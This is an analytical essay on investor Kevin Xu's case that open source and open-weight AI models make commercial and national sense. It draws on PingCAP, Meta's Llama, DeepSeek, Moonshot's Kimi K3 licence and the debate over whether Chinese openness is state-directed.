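# Kevin Xu's argument for open source as a national and commercial AI strategy

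## Who Kevin Xu is and what he argues

Kevin Xu is a technology investor who writes *Interconnected*, a newsletter in English and Chinese about technology companies, their investors and the governments that regulate them. (*Interconnects* is a different newsletter, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, though the two men have written together.) Since 2020 Xu has argued that open source, the practice of publishing software for anyone to read, use, change and share, is good business for companies and good policy for countries. He has since extended the argument to artificial intelligence, holding that a company can win users it could not otherwise reach by letting people download its AI models, and that Chinese companies have shown this. He thinks the United States should respond by backing its own open models, and that restricting open models would harm the country.

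### Career and interests

Xu studied law and computer science at Stanford and international relations at Brown. He founded an e-commerce company and a health insurance start-up, and served in the White House and the Commerce Department under President Obama, according to a biography in ChinaFile, an online magazine about China.

His view of open source comes mostly from later jobs. By 2018 he was General Manager of Global Strategy and Operations at PingCAP, a database company from Beijing. He speaks for the company under that title in *PingCAP bets on cloud native for its TiDB database platform* (2018), a case study by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software for cloud computing. In a long history of Chinese open source, published in Interconnected in March 2026, Xu writes that he led PingCAP's go-to-market, community and growth strategy outside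 China. He also advised Kyligence, a start-up built around the data-analysis project Apache Kylin, on expanding into the United States. Later he led international expansion strategy at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where most open-source developers store their code and collaborate on it. He also used to work for OSS Capital, a venture firm that backs open-source companies.

He now runs Interconnected Capital. In Interconnected's *H1 2026 Performance Update* (2026), he describes it as a long-only fund, meaning that it buys shares and does not bet on their fall, and says it invests in the hardware and software "picks and shovels" of the AI economy. Xu therefore has a stake in the subject. Anyone who downloads a model needs chips, servers and software to run it, so the spread of cheap models could well benefit a fund that owns shares in the suppliers. Closed models need the same equipment,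 though, so the fund could gain from them too. Xu's older ties may matter more, because he takes some of his best examples from companies that once paid him to help them grow, though he discloses this.

### PingCAP: a free database as a business

PingCAP is the clearest of those examples. Its three founders had built databases and infrastructure for Chinese internet companies, and they wanted to fix a weakness of MySQL, a popular free database. When a MySQL database outgrows one machine, engineers have to split it across several, which is called sharding, and keep track of which machine holds which record. PingCAP's first employee recalls in the company's *Build together beyond decade* that the initial goal was simply to end sharding.

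The founders' solution was TiDB, which looks to an application much like a single MySQL database but stores its data on many machines. Its upper layer, also called TiDB, handles queries, and its lower layer, TiKV, stores the data. A customer can add machines to either layer without changing the other.

PingCAP released its database, TiDB, for free in 2015 and put the code, bug reports and developers' discussions on GitHub. Its first employee remembers that this openness made customers trust the company more, though sceptics had expected the visible bugs to scare them away. This recollection comes from inside the company, ten years later, but the mechanism is easy to follow. A bank or retailer abroad had little reason to hand its records to a young Chinese start-up. But it could download the database, run it on a copy of its own data, read the code and watch how fast PingCAP fixed bugs before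 talking to a salesman. It would also still have the program if PingCAP later failed.

TiDB attracted developers and then investors. By 2020 it had more than 430 contributors around the world, according to *Managing a multilingual open source community*, a talk by a PingCAP employee (Jin, 2020). Xu recalls that in those years a few thousand GitHub "stars", the site's version of bookmarks, could easily draw a few million dollars of seed funding. He puts PingCAP's total venture funding in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

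In August 2018 PingCAP gave up sole control of TiKV, the product's storage layer, by moving it to the CNCF, but kept the query layer. Xu gave a reason customers might care about such a move when he explained why PingCAP chose Kubernetes, a program for managing software across many machines. He told the CNCF that a foundation's ownership gave more confidence in the technology's future than the backing of one company. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a supplier whose home country makes some buyers nervous.

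The foundation promoted TiKV to its highest maturity level in September 2020. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces TiKV Graduation* (2020) reports that about 1,000 companies were running it in production, double the figure two years earlier, and that contributors to the core code had risen from 78 to 226. Users included the French video site Dailymotion and the Japanese streaming service U-Next. The foundation had also paid a security firm, Cure53, to audit the software, and Cure53 recommended it for public deployment. An outside audit is the strongest form of the trust Xu has in mind, because it doesn't depend on PingCAP's own claims. TiKV's users were international by then, but the four employers that the CNCF names among its seven maintainers were all Chinese.

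None of this shows how much money PingCAP made. Users who pay nothing are worth something to a company only if other users pay. By late 2018 PingCAP had previewed the product it meant to sell, a cloud version of TiDB that it would run for customers. In the second part of Interconnected's 2020 series *Open Source in China*, Xu points out that a start-up has to make its money from the open project itself, whereas a large technology company can publish software just to support another business. In the third part, he warns investors that GitHub's counts of stars and copies can look deceptively like consumer growth, and he treats whether an open-source project succeeds and whether it can be sold successfully as separate questions.

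Xu's account also has a selection problem, because it leaves out the start-ups that published their code and did not succeed. In the first part of *Open Source in China*, he found only two Chinese open-source start-ups that had raised meaningful funding and reached a decent size, PingCAP and Kyligence, and he had worked with both.

The closest comparison is OceanBase, a closed-source database developed by Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant. It broke the world record on TPC-C, a standard industry benchmark, in 2019, but Xu writes in Interconnected that it had limited success while TiDB flourished. Ant spun it out in 2020, and its code became public the next year. Xu reads this as a win for openness, but he also says OceanBase was handicapped by its close tie to a technology giant that other companies might not want to depend on. The effect of that tie can't be separated from the effect of the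 closed code with only one case.

### From code to weights

The formal definition of open source applies to this kind of software. According to the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a program is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, lists ten conditions that a licence must meet. Many such licences are permissive, meaning they allow almost any use, including commercial use. The best known of these are the MIT licence and Apache 2.0. Stricter licences require anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the changes on the same terms.

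An AI model doesn't fit this scheme well. The code that runs it is only a small part of it. The model is useful because of its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that the maker's computers adjust during training on huge amounts of data. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send their questions to its service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the training data.

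Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so that no data goes back to the maker. They can also train it further for a special purpose, probe it with as many questions as they like, measure what goes on inside it, and keep their copy if the maker changes its prices or shuts down. But they cannot retrace how the model was made. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* calls such a release "open distribution" and lists what stays hidden, including how the developers built the model, what they trained it on, and why it behaves as it does. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, says in the article that companies would have to hand over the training data before outsiders could test, reproduce or challenge the work.

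A permissive licence does not close this gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba has used Apache 2.0 for its Qwen models. Those licences define what people who download the weights may do with them, but contain no information about the training data.

Xu's definition of open source has loosened as his subject has shifted to AI. In 2020 he explained open source by the "four freedoms" to run, change, copy and distribute. In June 2026, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an op-ed he wrote with Lambert, defined it as "simply a process" for sharing, building and distributing technology in public, and acknowledged that open-source AI mostly takes the form of open-weight models. Many people in the industry use the term this way, and no agreed definition of open-source AI has changed that.

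Still, the looser usage matters for the argument, because only some of what worked for PingCAP carries over to models. The commercial part carries over well. A customer abroad can try an open-weight model for free, run it without asking the maker, and worry less about being locked in. Trust by inspection carries over poorly. A suspicious bank can pay someone to read TiKV's code, as the CNCF did, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way, so the bank has to test how the model behaves instead. The educational claim carries over in part. Xu groups code and weights together when he asks in Interconnected how students are to learn if they cannot "see and change the code (or weights)". A student can learn much from altering weights, but reading them does not explain how the model works in the way that reading a well-written program explains the program.

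### The 2020 essay

Xu argued for open source as national policy well before open-weight models became a political subject. In August 2020, he and Jordan Schneider, who writes the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, published an essay in WIRED, "The Future of American Industry Depends on Open Source Tech". Schneider reprinted its core in ChinaTalk as *American Industry's Future Depends on Open Source Tech*. They wrote that open source had become the fastest way to build new products and replace old technology, but was "conspicuously absent" from Washington's planned industrial policy for competing with China. They argued that this policy had the government pick winners, partly based on political influence, which helped individual companies hold market share without spurring wider innovation. For example, a few billion dollars more would not fix Intel's technical problems, but a healthier open-source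 ecosystem would put the country in a better position.

Xu and Schneider also argued that the United States should not fear sharing open technology with rivals, because transparency and collaboration "play to America's strengths". They acknowledged that foes as well as friends can copy the technology and learn from it, and that China's technology sector was already embracing open source to grow and to depend less on American suppliers.

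In the same month, Xu argued in Interconnected's *Can You Nationalize Open Source* that a state is wise to draw on open source but cannot take it over. He based this on the programmer Eric Raymond's description of open source as a gift culture, in which people earn status by giving good work away. If a state put such a community under its command, Xu argued, the engineers who matter would keep working wherever the best of their peers are.

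Xu's view has been steady since then, but the situation has reversed. In 2020 the worry was that American openness would help China. By 2026 Chinese companies were giving away models, American start-ups were building on them, and Xu was calling this a sign of American under-investment. The essay's claim that openness favours the United States now looks weaker, but its advice that Washington should support open source at home looks, if anything, more urgent.

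### The argument in four steps

Xu has not set out his case as a formal argument. Put together from the essays of 2020 and 2026, it runs as follows.

1. **Openness helps a company that is behind.** A newcomer with an unfamiliar or distrusted name can give its technology away and let people judge the performance for themselves. It forgoes some early revenue and gets users and reputation in return. For Chinese firms, which face slow growth at home and suspicion abroad, Xu calls open source a "necessary" part of any plan to expand overseas. PingCAP supports the claim about users better than it supports the claim about profit.

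2. **Chinese developers had learned to practise it.** DeepSeek's success in 2025 looked sudden from outside. Xu traces it to some two decades in which Chinese companies and volunteers first used other people's open software, then published their own, and picked up the skills of licensing and community-building on the way. The state embraced all this late and did not design it. If that is right, American officials are mistaken when they treat Chinese open models as an instrument of Beijing's plans.

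3. **A country gains education, competition and influence from openness.** Students learn from technology they can take apart, and small firms can challenge large ones without paying them first. These two benefits go to whoever uses an open model, wherever it was made. Influence is different, since it goes mainly to the country whose models the rest of the world adopts. Xu had an early version of this thought in 2020, when he wrote in the third part of *Open Source in China* that the habits of open source, such as public discussion and fair rule-making, could help China to be seen as trustworthy abroad.

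4. **Restricting open models would therefore hurt the United States.** American students and start-ups would lose tools they now use, and other countries, which want cheap and adaptable models as much as Americans do, would turn to China's. This step needs more than the three before it. It assumes that an American restriction would do little to slow the spread of Chinese models elsewhere, and that any danger from leaving capable models open to everyone is smaller than the loss from closing them off. Xu and Lambert grant that models near the frontier of capability deserve watching on security grounds, but they think that openness for the most part makes AI safer.

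## How giving a model away can pay a company

Xu first argues that a company with the best model has good reason to keep the weights private, because it can charge for access. A company with the third- or fourth-best model has less to lose, and it can damage the leader by giving its model away.

Companies usually charge for model use by the million tokens, which are short pieces of text. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 in computing to produce and the leader charges $10. A rival then releases a model that is nearly as good for free. Any inference provider, meaning a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them, can offer it, and competition among providers pushes its price towards $1. A customer who thinks the leader's extra quality is worth $3 will then pay the leader about $4 at most. The leader's price has fallen by more than half, even if the rival has gained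 no paying customers.

The publisher can also gain directly. Developers who try the free model report its faults and build tools that work with it, and some may want to work for the publisher. The publisher can then sell a hosted version to customers who don't want to run the model themselves, or sell another product that benefits when models are cheap.

But the publisher's hosted version faces the same competition as everyone else's, so the publisher can't charge much more than $1 either, even though it alone paid for the training. Giving a model away therefore suits a company that doesn't need to make money from the model itself.

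### Meta and openness as defence

In June 2023, a few months after Meta released its first Llama model, Xu argued in Interconnected's *Meta Wants to Make AI Moatless* that Meta might be trying to turn all general-purpose AI models into a commodity. He had first thought the release was an attempt to win public trust, but now he saw it as "open source as defense", a strategy Meta had used before.

In 2009 Facebook (now Meta) began redesigning its data centres, down to the racks and power supplies, to cope with its growth. It then published the designs, which became the Open Compute Project. Suppliers who wanted Facebook's business had to make compatible equipment, which weakened the hold their proprietary technology gave them. Xu's other examples are Google's release of Kubernetes in 2014, which challenged Amazon's lead in cloud computing, and Android, which challenged the iPhone. In both cases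 the leader lost some ground but continued to do well, and Xu expected the same for OpenAI.

Xu was partly guessing at Meta's motives, but Mark Zuckerberg had just cited the Open Compute Project on a podcast when explaining why Meta published its models. Xu made the same case in a spring 2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *Sovereign AI*, stressing that Meta earns its money from advertising and can give away technology it doesn't need to sell. He also said it is still debatable whether open source is a good way to sell things, but that nobody disputes its value for recruiting.

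Xu's strategy depends on what the company sells. He writes that publishing the data-centre designs would have backfired if Facebook had entered the cloud business, as it briefly considered doing, because it would have been giving away what it wanted to sell.

His next post on the subject, *Llama 2 is China Cloud's Best Friend* (Interconnected, August 2023), is about the companies that host free models. He writes that open-source technology is easy to customise and trust but hard to use, and that cloud companies make money by making it easier to use. Alibaba's cloud was offering Llama 2 within eight days of its release, and Baidu soon followed. Both companies had their own models, but offering a famous American one made them more competitive abroad.

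Makers of open-source databases had complained for years that cloud companies, especially Amazon, earned billions from their work and gave nothing back. Meta's licence had a clause to prevent this. As Xu describes it, a company whose Llama 2 product reached more than 700 million monthly users had to get a separate licence from Meta. Meta had a huge advertising business and could do without this revenue, but Zuckerberg told investors that companies like Microsoft, Amazon and Google should pay Meta a share if they resold the model. He expected little from this in the near term, and Meta's finance chief said the company did not foresee a separate line of revenue from Llama.

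Meta has been less consistent since. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of very advanced AI meant the company would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Meta spent heavily on a new research division, Superintelligence Labs, and kept its Muse Spark model closed. Then in August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models distilled from the larger Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. It also announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*).

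These reversals show that Meta has no fixed commitment to openness, but they fit the mechanism fairly well, since it implies that a company will close its models when it hopes to lead and open them when it has fallen behind. Nolan suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would put it back where it was in 2023. Still, Zuckerberg cited danger as his reason for caution in 2025, and Meta's behaviour alone can't show whether danger or market position mattered more. A company that took the lead and kept publishing its best model would be a clearer test.

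The results are a bigger problem for the theory than the reversals. Nolan writes that Llama gave Meta influence over what developers built, but rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Meta may have held down their prices, but it did not leave them "moatless". The technology writer Siegler calls Meta's prospects of profiting from openness this time "completely unproven".

### DeepSeek, a lab without a business model

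Under Xu's condition, publishing a model should hurt a company whose main product is that model. Chinese AI start-ups are much closer to that position than Meta is, and DeepSeek and Moonshot dealt with the problem in different ways.

DeepSeek at first did not need to make money from its models. In January 2026 Xu conceded in Interconnected's *No Business Model* that DeepSeek's models were no longer the most capable, cheapest, or most open of the open models. He thought the company's only lasting advantage was that it had no outside investors and so no pressure to earn. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the research with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which made more than $700 million in 2025. DeepSeek did sell access to its models, but it kept cutting the price.

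Xu saw two benefits inside the company. Researchers did not have to compete with product teams for scarce chips, and no share options or soaring valuations made colleagues jealous of one another. Everyone could work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Liang hadn't planned this, since he had tried to raise venture capital in 2023 and failed.

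Funding from a hedge fund explains how DeepSeek could afford to give its models away, but not how doing so made money. Few other labs could copy this arrangement, because they would need a very profitable hedge fund to support them.

The arrangement also ended within months. Xu had ended his post by warning that if DeepSeek ever let in an outside investor, what made it special "would be ruined for good". In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, worth more than $7 billion, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the main backers (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). A round of nearly $16 billion followed in October, with some of the money coming from powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits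 $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that annualized revenue more than doubled in a few months to $1 billion, and attributes the growth partly to a price rise.

It is too early to say whether Xu's warning was right. Liang put in a controlling share of the June round himself and repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The investors may therefore have less influence than Xu feared. DeepSeek has also kept publishing, most recently an open-source framework for AI agents. But it has raised its prices and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares, so it has a business model or will soon need one.

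### Moonshot's move from closed to open

Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, started with a closed model, the first Kimi. Interconnected reports that this model did so poorly the company decided to publish the weights of later versions. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers there found the later models cheap and good at coding. By July 2026 its new model, Kimi K3, was on the front page of the *New York Times*.

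This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of Xu's claim, since the same company tried both approaches, but its models also got much better in between. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert notes that K3 came third on an overall index of model capability, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best. A closed model that good would have made news too. Openness probably helped most earlier, when an unknown Chinese company had to persuade foreign programmers to try its model, as PingCAP once had to with its database.

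Releasing a model openly also helps when a company is short of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its machines. A closed lab in that position has to turn customers away or rent more computers, but Moonshot could let other companies run the model on their own machines, provided it found a way to be paid.

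### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot's approach was to introduce a new licence. It had released the previous generation, Kimi K2, in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition. That licence required no payment, but any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026).

The licence published with the weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps the naming rule and adds a second condition for companies that sell "Model as a Service". Such companies give customers direct access to a model, with real control over what they put into it or how they train it further. If a company of this kind and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The threshold counts all of the group's revenue,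 including revenue unrelated to K3. Internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

Consider three hypothetical companies. The first runs the model only for its own staff, the second resells access to the model and has $5 million in annual revenue, and the third is a cloud company that sells access to the model and has $50 million in annual revenue. None of them belongs to a larger group or has close to 700 million users.

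| User | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Llama 2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm using the model internally | Free | Free | Free, whatever its revenue |
| Reseller with $5 million a year | Free | Free | Free |
| Cloud company with $50 million a year | Free | Free | Needs an agreement with Moonshot |

Only the cloud company is affected, and only under the K3 licence. It would not have to display the name, because it takes in about $4 million a month and the naming rule starts at $20 million. If it sold a legal research tool with K3 built in and gave customers no direct access to models, it wouldn't need an agreement.

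Meta's clause was meant for a handful of giants, but Interconnected calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. K3 is still an open-weight model, but its licence is less permissive than MIT or Apache 2.0. The change also has a legal drawback, since contracts with American companies give the American government something to regulate.

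Charging the hosts also eases the price pressure on the leader. In the example with invented prices, competition among hosts pushed the price of using the free model down to about $1. If hosts had to hand over 30% of their revenue, they would need to charge at least $1.43 to cover the same computing cost, and the leader could raise its own price by the same 43 cents.

### Who gets the revenue

A company that gives a model away can evidently still find paying customers, even when others offer the same model. Moonshot's sales are the best evidence against the main objection to giving models away, which is that the publisher pays for the training while others collect the revenue. Its annual recurring revenue (ARR) passed $100 million in early March 2026, according to *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a report by the Chinese business outlet LatePost on Moonshot's application to list its shares in Hong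 Kong. *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that ARR reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June, citing people familiar with the company who spoke to Bloomberg. Moonshot reached these figures before K3, when other companies could sell access to Kimi without paying Moonshot anything.

These figures need some care, however, because ARR can mean either subscription income or a recent period's total revenue scaled up to a year. LatePost notes that Chinese AI companies often don't explain which they are using. ARR can also differ widely from actual sales. Zhipu, another Chinese lab that publishes weights, reported revenue of 954 million yuan (about $140 million) for the first half of 2026 but an ARR of $1.6 billion in August. ARR isn't profit either, and each additional sale uses expensive computing power. The figures also don't show how much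 other hosts earned from Kimi, which is what the objection is about.

Moonshot has so far done better with investors than with customers. LatePost puts Moonshot's valuation at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $35 billion after a funding round in July 2026, more than 100 times its June ARR. Giving its models away helped make the company famous, and fame helps companies raise money, as GitHub stars did for PingCAP's generation. But investors will eventually expect Moonshot to earn enough from customers to give them a return.

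Alibaba has tried a different solution. In April 2026, on the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, Alibaba kept its best model, Qwen3.6-Max, closed, according to AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion*. Alibaba owns China's largest cloud business, and a model that customers can't get elsewhere may bring them to its other services. This counts against the simplest version of Xu's argument, that free models are good advertising for a cloud company, because Alibaba judged at least once that its best model was worth more as an exclusive. It did not stick to this policy, and by August it had published the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to a headline carried with LatePost's report.

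Moonshot has no large cloud of its own, so it can't easily copy Alibaba and instead wants a share of other companies' sales. In late August 2026 it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3 on their clouds, according to a Reuters report summarised in China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage and might not have led to a deal, but Interconnected had reported in July that some American companies were already signing agreements.

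If the large clouds accept such terms, the revenue objection is much weaker. But open models compete with each other as well as with closed ones, which limits what Moonshot can ask for. A cloud company that finds the terms too expensive can instead offer a rival model released under the MIT licence, such as one of DeepSeek's, and keep all the revenue.

Companies with leading closed models still seem able to charge more. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026, the model scored about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Moonshot's own tests, yet Opus cost twice as much, according to Willison (2026). Customers may see a difference that the tests don't measure, or they may be slow to switch. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that open models are about to make AI a commodity, and in *On Kimi K3* he expected K3 to usually lose to the top closed models.

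Moonshot has also begun to sell its models before giving them away. K3 was available only on Moonshot's own platform for 11 days before the company published the weights. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro the same way, promising to release the weights by 4 November. If openness is mainly a strategy for companies that are behind, Moonshot should become less open as it catches up. Its new licence and these delays suggest that it may already be doing so.

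## Why Chinese labs publish their models

China's leading labs have published their models far more often than America's, though any company that has fallen behind has a reason to do so. Xu attributes the difference mostly to history. His March 2026 piece for Interconnected traces the two decades of open-source practice that he thinks prepared China's AI labs to publish their models.

### From Alibaba to DeepSeek

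By 2008 the online retailer Alibaba was Asia's largest database customer. Its systems ran on IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, which had become very expensive and still could not keep up with the number of shoppers. Its engineers spent five years replacing them with ordinary servers and a version of MySQL, and switched off the last IBM minicomputer in May 2013. Xu writes that they wanted lower costs and more capacity, and were not trying to free China from American technology. The choice of MySQL supports his account, since Oracle had owned MySQL since 2010.

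Other Chinese companies copied Alibaba, but at first most of them used open software and contributed little. Some of the projects they published had failed internally, often with instructions only in Chinese. In 2014 a few enthusiasts founded Kaiyuanshe ("Open Source Society"), a volunteer group that taught programmers how to propose changes to a project, review each other's code and keep a community going. It also helped draft the first bilingual Chinese-English licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Meanwhile, start-ups such as PingCAP were publishing software for users worldwide.

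Huawei had a more urgent reason to publish. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from American chips and from Google's Android ecosystem. Until then Huawei had been content to contribute to other people's projects, but now it had to replace much of what it used and get outside developers to adopt the replacements. Within about a year and a half it had published a server operating system, a database, an AI framework and a system for phones. The OpenAtom Foundation, China's first open-source foundation with government backing, grew out of the phone system.

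In Xu's account, the state got involved only at this point. "Made in China 2025", the 2015 industrial plan, did not mention open source. The technology ministry's 2021 plan mentioned it 27 times and set a target of two or three open-source communities with "global influence" by 2025. One of the ministry's first interventions did little good. In 2020 it chose Gitee, a Chinese imitation of GitHub, as the preferred site for hosting code, so companies copied their projects there but kept working on GitHub.

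DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its full reasoning visible, and then published more of its tools every day for a week. Xu considers this a standard open-source launch, done very well. Moonshot's founder later answered programmers' questions on Reddit in English, which Xu thinks a Chinese founder would hardly have dared to do a few years earlier.

The link between the volunteers and the AI labs is the weak point in this history. Xu credits Kaiyuanshe with the labs' skill in licensing and community-building, but he leaves open whether Moonshot's founder ever attended one of its webinars. AI researchers could have picked up the same habits from their own field, where people have long published code with their papers.

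Xu attributes the labs' openness to slow growth at home and distrust abroad, and this explanation has better support. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), describes the same distrust. Li says the company would not get into the American market without openness because "people just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model on the maker's own computers. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek.

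Zhipu's case suggests that labs were also imitating a successful rival. But Chinese labs were already publishing open models before R1. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, uses a count by the research group Epoch AI in which Chinese open models already outnumbered Chinese closed ones in 2023. The total number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622.

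### Three structural advantages

In June 2025 Xu had offered a different kind of explanation, based on how Chinese AI research is organised. His Interconnected article *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* builds on a podcast interview with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks. Xu lists three advantages: expertise, data, and openness as the default.

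Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, often says that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. Xu traces this claim to a study that put China's share of the top fifth of AI researchers at 47%. The study counted researchers by where they did their undergraduate degrees, so the figure does not show how many stayed to work in China. Xu adds that China has many specialists in manufacturing and biotechnology, who matter for reinforcement learning. This training method scores a model's attempts at a task, and someone who knows the work has to decide what deserves a good score.

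Even in 2025, Xu was cautious about China's data, because censors keep deleting Chinese web pages and companies such as Tencent and ByteDance keep what their users write inside their own apps. He still thought China had an advantage, partly because its factories produce a lot of detailed industrial data and partly because American labs had stayed out of the Chinese market and left its internet data to local rivals. The second reason is doubtful, because a lab that doesn't sell its chatbot in China misses Chinese users' conversations but can still collect public web pages in Chinese.

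A year later, after visiting most of the leading Chinese labs, he largely withdrew the claim. *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026) calls it a "myth" that China has a data advantage in building frontier models. American labs buy millions of dollars' worth of data from companies that pay engineers and consultants to label and assess it. China has no comparable industry, and a team that had tried local suppliers told Xu the quality was poor. He still thinks China is ahead in manufacturing data. Luong also expects industrial data to help China, but reports that other good data is in short supply there. A co-founder of Zhipu has called the country's good data "fragmented and scattered".

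Of the three advantages, only close ties to universities can explain why Chinese labs publish, since expertise and data would help a closed lab just as much. Xu argues that academics share their work by default, and that Chinese labs do too because they are unusually close to universities. A lab that publishes can also attract researchers who want an industry salary without giving up open research.

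Xu noted one "interesting hold out", ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed. By spring 2026, other labs were also keeping models closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* lists new closed models from Alibaba, Z.ai and the video company Kuaishou, along with the flagship models of Tencent and Baidu, and says the labs closed them because they needed money. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's engineers wanted to release everything, while its managers wanted to keep the revenue from paid access. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Baidu's earlier move from closed to open models, which came before it closed its flagship again.

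Several labs have since switched back, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.8. Each company seems to decide again with every model whether to publish it, rather than publishing by default. The academic habit probably still affects that decision, since it gives engineers an argument for publishing and means managers have to justify a closed release.

### Shared parts and duplicated work

Drawing on Stoica's interview, Xu argues that when a lab publishes weights or a tool for faster training, other labs can build on it and work on unsolved problems. Stoica believes the leading American labs are instead all doing more or less the same work in secret, and learn from each other mainly by hiring each other's staff. Xu suspects that this secrecy wastes a good part of the $365 billion that six large American companies were expected to spend on data centres for cloud computing and AI in 2025.

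Chinese labs have clearly shared work in this way. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. According to Luong, the most downloaded model in late 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had adapted from one of Alibaba's. Even ByteDance, the holdout in Xu's account, saves work by using a competitor's published weights, and it publishes some small models of its own.

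The spending comparison is much less convincing. Data centres also serve customers, and a company with twice as many customers needs more machines whether or not it shares its research. Chinese cloud companies spent less than $40 billion in 2025, but American export controls kept the best chips from them, so their low spending doesn't prove they were efficient. Xu concedes that Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and DeepSeek will all keep building their own infrastructure. American labs can also download Chinese weights and read Chinese papers, so sharing helps China's rivals too.

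Sharing hasn't made up for the lack of chips either. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind because of it. The chip shortage may be a simpler reason for sharing than academic culture, because labs that can't do many large training runs have more to gain from each other's results.

### Is it a state strategy?

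Xu says that in China "the bureaucrats followed the code and the community, not the other way around." He calls it "historically inaccurate" to see Chinese open models as another case of Beijing flooding the world with subsidised goods, as many people in Washington do.

Luong disagrees, and titles one part of her paper "State-Directed Open AI". She starts earlier than Xu does, with Red Flag Linux, a government-funded attempt to replace Microsoft Windows that the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched in the early 2000s. The national AI plan of 2017 promoted open-source platforms, four years before the ministry document that Xu treats as the turning point. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces Xi Jinping's current phrase "open source and openness" to the same plan, written before anyone knew that large language models were coming.

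These examples weaken Xu's chronology. He allows that a few lower-level officials may have studied open source in the early years, but a state-funded operating system and a line in a national plan show more government involvement than that. But they don't show that officials caused the labs to publish their models. Luong lists many kinds of state support, including electricity discounts of up to 50% for data centres and subsidies for companies that use AI models, but closed labs benefit from cheap electricity too. Three local governments have put millions into open-source AI specifically, which is little compared with the billions that DeepSeek raised from investors. ChinaTalk found that officials had started to praise open source in policy documents but that the money for it "hasn't materialized". Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or was forced into it by the shortage of chips.

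Some Chinese writers do want the kind of strategy Washington fears. One is Liu, who runs a robotics company and a research centre in Shenzhen. In *China's AI Gambit*, a 2025 essay that ChinaTalk translated, he takes the early internet as his model. The US Defense Department paid for the communication rules known as TCP/IP, had them built into a free version of the Unix operating system, and ordered its own networks to switch to them on 1 January 1983. The rest of the world adopted the code because it was free and ready to use, and American engineers went on to lead the bodies that revised the rules. Liu wants China to do the same with AI by exporting products with open Chinese standards built in, so that buyers adopt the standards too. He also proposes a state fund for open source and a Chinese rival to Hugging Face.

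Liu's essay is one scholar's proposal, and if anything it supports Xu's account of the timing. In June 2025, Liu was urging officials to organise something that companies had already begun, and he thought China was still far behind in open-source communities and standard-setting.

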